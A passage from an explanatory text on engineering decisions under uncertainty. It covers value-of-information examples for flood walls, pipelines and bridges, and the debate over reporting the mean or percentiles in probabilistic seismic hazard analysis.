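| Load parameter $M$ | €336,000 | 37% |
| Capacity of system 2 | €81,000 | 7% |
| Damage per unit of excess | €2,000 | 1% |
| Capacity of system 3 | 0 | 0 |

The most valuable measurement is of system 1's capacity, even though the owner currently plans to build system 2. System 1 is 2 million euros cheaper to build, and it becomes the best choice if its capacity turns out to be high enough to bring its expected damage below 2.84 million euros. System 3 would not be the best choice even if it were certain never to fail, because building it costs 17 million euros, more than the expected total cost of system 2.

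The damage per unit of excess is quite uncertain, with a standard deviation equal to a third of its mean, but it affects all three systems in the same direction. The owner would switch to system 1 only if the damage per unit were less than about 45% of its expected value, and to system 3 only if it were more than about 2.8 times that value, both of which are very unlikely.

Learning all the fixed unknowns together would be worth €920,000, which Straub and colleagues call the expected value of the perfect model. Learning the load would be worth €1.88 million, more than learning any other single quantity. They calculated this figure but left it out of their table of sensitivities, because nothing can reduce the uncertainty about the load once $M$ is known. Learning both the load and the fixed unknowns would be worth €2.3 million in total. An owner who knew the highest future load could build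 the cheapest wall able to withstand it, but nobody can know that load when the wall has to be built.

Past loads are still worth recording because they provide information about $M$. As records accumulate, their value approaches €336,000, the value of learning $M$ exactly, but can't exceed it.

The value of information also depends on how finely the owner can adjust the design. In another version of the example, the owner can choose any average capacity for €3 million plus €1 million per unit. The best choice is then 11.9, and learning the damage per unit of excess is worth €61,000 instead of €2,000, because almost any finding now changes the best design a little, while most findings would not change a choice among only three systems.

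### Large uncertainties that leave the choice the same

Engineers often rank unknowns by how much of the variance in a model's output each one explains. This can direct research towards quantities that do not affect the decision. Straub and colleagues found a clear example when they helped assess three regions of Switzerland for an underground radioactive-waste repository. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years.

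The rate of rock uplift explains much of the variance in that probability in all three regions. But faster uplift increases the probability everywhere, and the Nördlich Lägern region has the lowest probability at any plausible rate. Learning the rate would therefore have no value for choosing between the regions on this criterion. The same was true of every other unknown in the model, so this choice alone did not justify more research on erosion. The organisation responsible for the repository chose Nördlich Lägern after considering 13 criteria in all.

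Information is worth most when the options are closely matched. The researchers also considered a possible flood-detention basin on the Danube in Bavaria, using a model that was still under development. The basin would cost €41.8 million and prevent an estimated €48.5 million of damage over 100 years, so building it is the better choice under the model. Of the three unknowns they discuss, the most valuable to learn is the ratio of indirect damage, such as lost business, to direct damage. Knowing it exactly would be worth €215,000, compared with about €200 for the exact heights of the dikes.

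Those figures assume that the owner discounts future benefits at 2% a year. At 1%, the expected net benefit rises from about 7 million to 27.7 million euros, and the value of learning any of the unknowns falls almost to zero. The ratio of indirect to direct damage still explains about a third of the variance, but no plausible value of the ratio would now stop the owner from building the basin.

### Three ways to learn about a corroded pipe

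For the pipeline, the engineer can choose between several kinds of data. Agrell and Dahl model a steel pipe 800 mm across, with a wall about 20 mm thick and a corroded patch about 200 mm long. The pipe bursts when the pressure load $p_d$ exceeds its capacity, so failure occurs when

$$g = X_m\,p_{FE} - p_d \le 0.$$

Here $p_{FE}$ is the capacity calculated by a slow computer simulation, and $X_m$ is the ratio of the true capacity to the calculated one. The epistemic uncertainties in this model are the depth of the defect, the average of $X_m$, and the simulation's output for inputs not yet run. The aleatory ones are the load, the wall thickness, the strength of the steel, the length of the defect, and the scatter in $X_m$.

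As before, inspections provide data on the depth, and laboratory tests provide data on $X_m$. Each further simulation run gives the calculated capacity for one more set of inputs.

The engineer wants to know whether the pipe's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. If it is, the pipe can stay in service. Otherwise, somebody has to intervene. The probability depends heavily on the depth of the defect. The average load is 15.75 megapascals (MPa). According to the simplified formula that Agrell and Dahl use in place of the full simulation, a typical pipe can withstand about 26.5 MPa if corrosion has removed 30% of the wall, but only about 14.7 MPa if it has removed 80%.

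Before any inspection, the engineer's estimate of the depth is 50% of the wall thickness, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. That leaves about a 2% chance that the defect is deeper than 80%, in which case the pipe would probably burst. The average failure probability is therefore well above the limit of 1 in 1,000. Simulations and laboratory tests alone can't bring it below that limit, so somebody has to measure the defect.

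Agrell and Dahl choose each experiment by looking one step ahead. For every available experiment, they consider the possible results, update the model on each one, and calculate how much uncertainty about the failure probability would remain. They then choose the experiment $e$ with the lowest score:

$$J(e) = \text{cost}(e) \times \frac{\text{expected uncertainty after } e}{\text{uncertainty now}}.$$

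They stop when the average failure probability is at least four standard deviations above or below the limit.

This worked well when all the experiments had similar costs, from 1 for a simulation run to 1.13 for the most precise defect measurement. In the simulated tests, corrosion had removed 30% of the wall. Each of the 100 repetitions began with one simulation run. On average, the method then needed 23 more runs, 10 laboratory tests and 2 defect measurements to establish that the failure probability was below the limit.

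The method can fail badly when experiments differ in cost. Suppose a defect measurement costs 100 times as much as a simulation run. A run that removed no uncertainty would have a score of 1, so the method would choose the measurement only if it removed more than 99% of the uncertainty. It could keep choosing cheap experiments indefinitely, even though none of them can answer the question. Agrell and Dahl give the same warning and note that the total cost could grow without limit.

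Their measure of uncertainty is also only a proxy for the value of a better decision. It weights overestimates and underestimates of the failure probability equally, although they acknowledge that underestimating it is more serious. A full value-of-information calculation would include the costs of a burst and of an unnecessary repair.

### Planning several experiments ahead

Scoring each experiment by the uncertainty it removes per unit of cost would make the defect measurement look more attractive. But any method that looks only one step ahead can miss experiments that are useful only in combination. Agrell and colleagues show how this happens by turning their coin game into a ten-day project, where the coin represents a component that works on heads and fails on tails.

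Each day, the operator can test the component for $10,000, replace it for $100,000, use it, or end the project. Using it earns a million dollars if it works and loses a million if it fails. For an operator who wants the highest average total profit, a test is never the best choice, because using the component also reveals whether it works, and the average gain from using it is zero at worst, while a test always costs $10,000. Under the policy the researchers found by computer, the operator gambled on the component in this way and usually replaced it after a failure. In about half of the simulated projects, the component failed in use at least once.

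An added safety rule allows the operator to use the component only if the probability that it is the reliable type is above 0.9. A new component needs four successful tests in a row to pass, since three raise the probability to only 0.886. An operator who looks one step ahead would end the project on the first day, because a single test costs money and isn't enough to allow use. An operator who plans further ahead would start testing, because there is about a 51% chance of four successes in a row, after which each use is worth about $920,000 on average.

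Dynamic programming finds the best plan by working backwards. It first determines the best action on the last day for every possible state of knowledge, then uses those results to find the best action on the day before, and so on. If $W_k(s)$ is the value of being in state of knowledge $s$ before experiment $k$, then

$$W_k(s) = \max_e \Big\{-\text{cost}(e) + \mathbb{E}\big[W_{k+1}(s') \mid s, e\big]\Big\},$$

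where $s'$ is the state of knowledge after the result. This is easy for the coin, because a single probability describes everything the operator knows about it. For the pipeline, the state of knowledge includes the inputs and output of every simulation run so far, and the number of possible states is far too large to work through.

Agrell and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a computer improves a policy by trial and error, and trained the policy on simulated pipelines. A neural network estimates the long-run value of each type of experiment from the data collected so far. The network adds up a contribution from each simulation run, so the order of the runs doesn't matter.

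The assumed costs were 10 for a defect measurement, 1 for a laboratory test and 0.1 for a simulation run. A policy succeeded if, within 40 experiments, it brought the average failure probability at least two standard deviations above or below the limit. The learned policy succeeded in 94% of trials, compared with about 60% both for choosing experiments at random and for repeating a fixed cycle of ten simulation runs, one laboratory test and one defect measurement.

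This shows that adapting to results can be much better than following a fixed schedule. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from looking further ahead, because the researchers did not compare the learned policy with the one-step method on the same task. They still used the one-step method to choose the inputs for each simulation run.

### How a wrong label distorts spending

If an analyst treats a varying quantity as a fixed unknown, information can look more valuable than it is. In the flood-wall example, treating the load as something the owner could learn would raise the apparent value of research from €920,000 to €2.3 million. The owner might then spend €1 million on studies that can't repay their cost. An analyst who also assumed that the load would be the same in every flood might recommend the cheapest wall able to withstand the last one.

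The opposite mistake makes useful measurements look worthless. Suppose a collapse of the footbridge would cost $10 million, and strengthening it for $300,000 would remove the risk. With one girder strength throughout, the probability of failure within 50 years was 2.0%. The expected loss is $200,000, so without more information the owner should not strengthen the bridge.

A test that revealed the girder's strength exactly would let the owner strengthen the bridge only if the strength was below about 33 (a probability of about 4.4%). The expected cost of strengthening and of any remaining failures would fall to about $17,000, so the test is worth about $183,000.

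If the analyst wrongly lets the strength vary from year to year, the calculated probability of failure within 50 years rises to 12.5% and the expected loss to $1.25 million. The owner would then immediately spend $300,000 to strengthen a bridge that very probably didn't need it. The test would seem to have no value, because measuring this year's strength would not help predict the strength in the next 49 years.

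The pipeline model may contain this mistake. Apart from further corrosion, the wall thickness and the strength of the steel don't change from day to day, but the model treats both as aleatory, so it can't be used to calculate the value of measuring them. The effect is probably modest, because their standard deviations are 3% and 6% of their averages, compared with 10% for the scatter in $X_m$.

An engineer can correctly label an uncertainty as epistemic or aleatory and still not know whether it can be reduced before the decision has to be made. No inspection can reveal the strength of the buried anchor, however valuable it would be to know. A wind forecast can be very useful to someone deciding whether to close the footbridge overnight, but it doesn't help the designer, who has to choose the girder years earlier.

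## Reporting an average or a range: earthquake hazard

The designer of a dam or nuclear plant has to decide how much earthquake shaking the structure should withstand, usually long before research could settle the question. The decision normally rests on a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. Analysts run this calculation with many alternative models and get different answers, which some report only as a weighted average and others as a range. Analysts have argued since 2005 about what these results mean, according to *logic trees*, a part of the manual for the hazard-calculation program OpenQuake.

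### From faults to a hazard curve

An engineer could try to avoid probabilities by designing for the worst possible earthquake. Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, explains why this fails. Someone can always plausibly propose a larger earthquake, or stronger shaking from the same one. A probabilistic analysis instead considers every earthquake that might matter, together with its frequency. It has five steps:

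1. List the faults and areas that could produce damaging earthquakes.
2. Estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each magnitude. In many regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each whole step up in magnitude.
3. Work out how far from the site those earthquakes could be.
4. Find the distribution of shaking for each magnitude and distance, using a ground-motion model fitted to past recordings.
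5. Combine the results for all the sources.

The last step uses the formula

$$\lambda(x) = \sum_i \nu_i \iint P(A > x \mid m, r)\, f_i(m, r)\,dm\,dr.$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the yearly rate at which the shaking $A$ exceeds $x$. Source $i$ produces $\nu_i$ earthquakes a year, and $f_i$ is the joint density of their magnitudes $m$ and distances $r$.

Baker's simplest example has one fault, which produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 kilometres from the site once a century on average. An old, simple ground-motion model gives a median peak acceleration of 0.376 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. The logarithm of the acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.57, so the probability that an earthquake causes more than 1 g is

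$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 1 - \ln 0.376}{0.57}\right) \approx 0.043.$$

Multiplying by 0.01 earthquakes a year gives a yearly rate of 0.00043, or about once in 2,300 years. Repeating the calculation for other accelerations gives the hazard curve, which plots the yearly rate against the strength of shaking.

Baker then adds a second fault, 20 kilometres away, which produces a magnitude 7.5 earthquake every 500 years on average. It raises the rate of shaking above 1 g to about 0.00075 a year. For shaking above about 1.5 g, it contributes more to the rate than the nearer fault, even though it ruptures only a fifth as often.

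### The logic tree

A single hazard curve accounts for the scatter in shaking but not for uncertainty about the models behind it. Analysts usually represent that uncertainty with a logic tree. Each fork is a choice they are unsure about, such as which ground-motion model to use, and each branch is one option with a weight. A complete path through the tree specifies one model and gives one hazard curve.

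Suppose analysts are unsure about the ground-motion model and the earthquake rate for Baker's single fault. They give a weight of 0.6 to his ground-motion model and 0.4 to an alternative with a median of 0.62 g and the same scatter. They give weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to earthquake rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 a year. Multiplying a model's weight by a rate's weight gives the weight of that combination.

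| Median shaking in one earthquake | Earthquakes a year | Weight | Yearly rate of shaking above 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.376 g | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.00021 |
| 0.376 g | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00043 |
| 0.376 g | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00086 |
| 0.62 g | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.0010 |
| 0.62 g | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.0020 |
| 0.62 g | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.0040 |

The weighted mean rate is 0.0012 a year. The median is 0.00086, and the 16th and 84th percentiles are 0.00043 and 0.0020.

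Even the average can mean two things. An analyst can average the rates and find the acceleration with a mean rate of 1 in 1,000 years, which here is 1.06 g. Or the analyst can find the 1,000-year acceleration on each path and average those, which gives 0.98 g. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, suggest that averaging the accelerations may be more rational, given how engineers use the results.

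### The case for the mean and the case for percentiles

McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) argue in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that a decision that needs a single number should always use the mean. They say this agrees with modern interpretations of probability and with how safety goals and cost-benefit analyses already work. The seismologist Roger Musson goes further, arguing that the mean is the hazard and that percentiles make no sense.

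Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer defended percentiles in the same year, arguing in part that the mean is very sensitive to the most severe branches of the tree. In the example, the most severe path has only 8% of the weight but accounts for more than a quarter of the mean rate. The effect grows with stronger shaking. At 2 g, the mean is nearly three times the median, and the rival ground-motion model accounts for almost 90% of the mean.

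This sensitivity can be appropriate, because if the rival model might be right, the danger it predicts is part of the risk and a decision maker should want it counted. But it also means that a small weight carelessly assigned to an extreme model can dominate the result, much as implausible rupture rates dominated the Korean valve calculation.

In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Marzocchi and colleagues side with the full distribution and explain their reasons with five biased coins. Tim has two coins, with chances of heads of 0.4 and 0.3. Tom has three, with chances of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Tim and Tom are equally likely to be the tosser, and each is equally likely to use any of his own coins. The probability of heads is therefore

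$$\tfrac14(0.4 + 0.3) + \tfrac16(0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8) \approx 0.54.$$

If somebody picks the tosser and the coin again before every toss, about 54% of a long run of tosses will be heads. But if one unknown person keeps tossing one unknown coin, the long-run share of heads will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%.

Marzocchi and colleagues argue that a hazard analysis is like the case with one unknown coin. The right branch of the tree is unknown but stays the same from year to year. The mean will therefore almost never equal the long-run frequency of strong shaking at the site.

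They seem right about this, but they also say that the mean is no better a summary of the distribution than the median or the mode. That goes too far for a single decision. Suppose a ticket for the next toss costs 60 cents and pays a dollar on heads. The mean chance of heads, 0.54, correctly implies an average loss of about 6 cents. The most probable chance, 0.7, implies a gain of 10 cents, and anyone who bought tickets on that basis would lose money on average. As the expected-utility result implies, only the mean matters for one toss, whether or not the coin will stay the same afterwards.

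The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. McGuire and colleagues address which single number is best for a decision. Marzocchi and colleagues mainly want to know where the true frequency lies, which matters when they test a forecast against decades of records. Someone can design a building to the mean and, without contradiction, expect the recorded frequency to differ from that mean.

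The dispute also concerns the branch weights. The formula for the mean treats them as probabilities, which requires exactly one branch to be correct. But every model simplifies, and hardly anyone thinks any branch is exactly true. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this is a problem only for people who read a branch as a claim that its model is true. Other analysts interpret a weight as the probability that a model is the one that should be used.

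Marzocchi and colleagues instead treat the branches as a sample of what experts might reasonably believe, and fit a smooth distribution to them. But a sample should come from a wider population, and analysts choose the models themselves. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, quote a 1998 objection that the results of several models are not a sample of a random variable, because their average and spread depend on which models the analyst picked.

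### Where the weights come from

SSHAC, the seismic hazard committee, wrote its 1997 guidance after EPRI and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached very different results for the same nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Their median hazard curves for a given site were broadly similar, but Livermore's mean hazard was much higher because its analysts expressed much more uncertainty. Uncertainty raised the girder's average failure probability above the value at the best estimate in the same way. An analyst who wants only the mean therefore still has to estimate the epistemic uncertainty well, and Jon Ake of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that leaving some of it out can bias the mean.

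Under SSHAC's guidance, proponents put forward models, evaluators judge them, and an integrator combines the judgements into a set of weights. The aim is to represent "the center, the body, and the range of technical interpretations" among informed specialists. The experts have to agree that the combined distribution represents the group or the wider scientific community, but they don't have to agree on a model.

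The guidance also defines four levels of study, ranging from Level 1, in which a small team works from published information, to Level 4, in which many experts take part in a highly formal process that can last years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published updated guidelines in 2018.

Zanetti and colleagues point out that the combined model may be one that no individual expert believes, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for it. SSHAC assigns that responsibility to the integrator.

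Experts also often give only qualitative judgements, such as "more credible". Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that turning these into exact weights is partly arbitrary. This choice affects percentiles as well as the mean. If the analysts in the example had chosen weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for the ground-motion models instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the mean rate of shaking above 1 g would have fallen by about 15%, but the median would have halved.

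Zanetti would replace the weights with a nested set of ranges for the hazard. Experts would have more confidence in the wider ranges, and higher-stakes decisions would require a range in which they had more confidence. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide how much confidence a nuclear plant requires.

### The 1997 review

The National Academies panel that reviewed SSHAC's work doubted that the epistemic range was a sound basis for decisions. The panel compared two models for an eastern US site and showed that adding detail to a model can widen the range while leaving the mean about the same.

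Baker's single-fault example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the ground-motion model and the earthquake rate are known, but there are no recordings from the site. An analyst who makes the ergodic assumption treats all the scatter of 0.57 as aleatory, leaving no epistemic uncertainty, so every percentile has the same value. A second analyst attributes part of the scatter to an unknown but permanent effect of the ground under the site, with a standard deviation of 0.40, which leaves an aleatory scatter of about 0.41.

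| Yearly rate of shaking above 1 g | Median | Mean | 84th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scatter treated as aleatory | 0.00043 | 0.00043 | 0.00043 |
| Effect of the site treated as a fixed unknown | 0.00008 | 0.00043 | 0.00077 |

The panel concluded that a decision based on any percentile, including the median, depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, since the ground under the site stays the same from one earthquake to the next. But the comparison shows that percentiles from two studies mean the same thing only if the studies' models are equally simplified.

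The panel did not conclude that the mean is always enough. It drew on a 1995 study by Daniele Veneziano of how the mean might change as scientists learn more. The decision should depend only on the mean's present value if that value is likely to stay the same over the life of a project. Otherwise, it should also account for possible changes, because a rise can force an expensive retrofit while a fall usually saves little.

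Suppose the site in the logic-tree example has a plant designed for 1 g, and regulations require the mean rate of stronger shaking to be below 0.0015 a year. The present mean of 0.0012 meets the limit. But research over the next ten years will show which ground-motion model is right. There is a 60% chance that the mean will fall to about 0.0005 and a 40% chance that it will rise to 0.0022, above the limit. If a retrofit would cost $50 million, the expected cost of retrofitting is $20 million before discounting. The owner should therefore spend an extra $10 million on a stronger plant now, if that would meet the limit either way. If no new research were expected, the owner would not have this reason to spend the money.

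This decision depends on the uncertainty that research could resolve during the plant's life, which may be much less than the full epistemic range. The panel thought that estimating this resolvable part directly would be too demanding, even for critical facilities, so it suggested reporting each expert's mean hazard instead. Those means don't depend on how an expert divides the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatory parts, and their spread gives a rough idea of how far opinion could move. The panel admitted that this substitute is imperfect because it assumes that new evidence may prove one of the present experts right.

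### How wide the ranges are in practice

The most recent comparison covers thirty site studies, all but one of them for nuclear facilities. Fourteen followed SSHAC's guidance. In *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026) collected results for sites in Europe, the Americas, South Africa and Japan, at return periods from 475 to 100,000 years. They measured the width of each range in four ways, for peak acceleration and for the response of structures that sway with periods of 0.2 seconds and 1 second.

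| Measure | Definition | Usual values |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_{\text{haz}}$ | Standard deviation of the logarithm of the shaking, fitted to the reported percentiles | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Unc | 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the 84th percentile divided by the 16th | 30 to 50 |
| $\sigma_\mu$ | Uncertainty in the ground-motion model that would by itself explain the gap between mean and median | 0.3 to 0.6 |
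| $R$ | Mean shaking divided by median shaking | 1.0 to 1.5 |

A $\sigma_{\text{haz}}$ of 0.3 to 0.6 means that the 84th percentile of the shaking is 1.8 to 3.3 times the 16th. The corresponding range of exceedance rates is much wider because hazard curves are steep. If the rate is proportional to $x^{-k}$ with $k = 2.5$, an uncertainty of a factor of 2.7 in the shaking corresponds to a factor of about 12 in the rate.

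The same steepness connects $R$ to $\sigma_\mu$. If the logarithm of the shaking is uncertain with standard deviation $\sigma_\mu$, the mean rate is $e^{k^2\sigma_\mu^2/2}$ times the median rate. Moving along the curve converts a factor in the rate into its $k$-th root in the shaking, so

$$R = e^{k\sigma_\mu^2/2}, \qquad \sigma_\mu = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln R}{k}}.$$

With $k = 2.5$ and a typical $R$ of 1.2, $\sigma_\mu$ is about 0.38, so the results can range widely even when the mean is only 20% above the median. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas prefer $\sigma_{\text{haz}}$ and consider $R$ a poor measure because it reflects the skew of the results more than their spread.

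The researchers expected the ranges to widen for rarer shaking, but found almost no change with return period. In *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* (2014), Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues had also found no consistent widening between return periods of 475 and 2,475 years. They suggested that a poorly understood source may cause most of the frequent shaking at a site, while a better understood one causes most of the rare shaking.

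Both comparisons found more uncertainty in stable regions, where earthquakes are rare and data are scarce, than in active ones. They differ on whether a more elaborate study gives a wider range. In the 2014 comparison, Level 3 and 4 studies had Unc values of around 40, while some regional and national studies had values of around 20. In 2026, SSHAC level made little difference, although results from Level 3 studies varied less than those from studies outside the SSHAC process. The findings are compatible because the 2026 comparison left out national and regional maps. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas also suggest that strict nuclear regulation may have made the site studies more alike, whether or not they formally followed SSHAC.

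For peak acceleration, the range was often narrower at the surface of soil sites than on the bedrock below. This surprised the researchers, who expected uncertainty about the soil to add to uncertainty about the bedrock. At Hanford in Washington State, $\sigma_{\text{haz}}$ was about 0.8 on hard rock and 0.45 on the soil above. The range may be narrower on soil because soil weakens very strong shaking more than moderate shaking, which lowers the high percentiles and leaves the low ones almost unchanged.

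A few studies had values of $\sigma_{\text{haz}}$ far outside the usual limits. Livermore's 1994 results for the Vogtle plant in Georgia had values of about 0.9 for peak acceleration and 1.2 for the other two measures of shaking, while a study of the Krško plant in Slovenia had only about 0.1 for peak acceleration.

A range may be narrow because the data are good or because the analysts considered too few alternatives. Repeat studies of the same site usually gave narrower ranges. At Yucca Mountain, however, $\sigma_{\text{haz}}$ for the 1-second measure rose from about 0.2 in a preliminary study to 0.5 in the Level 4 study that followed, probably because the later analysts described their uncertainty more fully, not because they knew less.

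Aldama-Bustos and Douglas recommend that every study report the size of its epistemic uncertainty and offer their results as a benchmark. They also warn analysts against anchoring, or relying too heavily on earlier studies. If analysts adjusted their weights until the range looked normal, agreement between studies would no longer be evidence that the range was reasonable.

### The mean for design and percentiles for emergencies

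Regulations and building codes typically specify the mean hazard for design, according to *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* (Liou and Abrahamson, 2024). Zanetti quotes a 2021 textbook that calls the mean "the nearly universal choice" for summarising results. The NRC's guide to licence changes also uses averages. In 1997, however, the National Academies panel noted that many people preferred the median because it was more stable. Some designers still use the 84th percentile.

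Liou and Abrahamson keep the mean for design but propose using the higher percentiles for emergency planning. After designing a structure, engineers would calculate how badly stronger shaking would damage it if the hazard at one of those percentiles turned out to be correct, so that planners could prepare for that damage.

Suppose a hospital at the site in the logic-tree example has to withstand the 1,000-year shaking, which is 1.06 g on the mean curve and 1.29 g on the 84th-percentile curve. The engineers design for 1.06 g and then find that at 1.29 g the building would remain standing but lose its water supply. The city could plan to bring in water tankers, which would cost far less than strengthening the whole building. This seems a sensible use of percentiles, because construction spending is still based on the average risk, while the emergency plan covers a worse but plausible case.

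An emergency plan based on a range of hazard estimates is unreliable if the range is too narrow. Liou and Abrahamson warn that the true hazard will generally not lie within the epistemic range if the models are highly simplified. In the one-fault example, the analyst who treated all the scatter as aleatory reported a rate of 0.00043 at every percentile, although the true rate could easily have been 0.00008 or 0.00077. An emergency planner given that analysis would see no difference between the mean and the 84th percentile, and so no reason to prepare for shaking worse than the design level.
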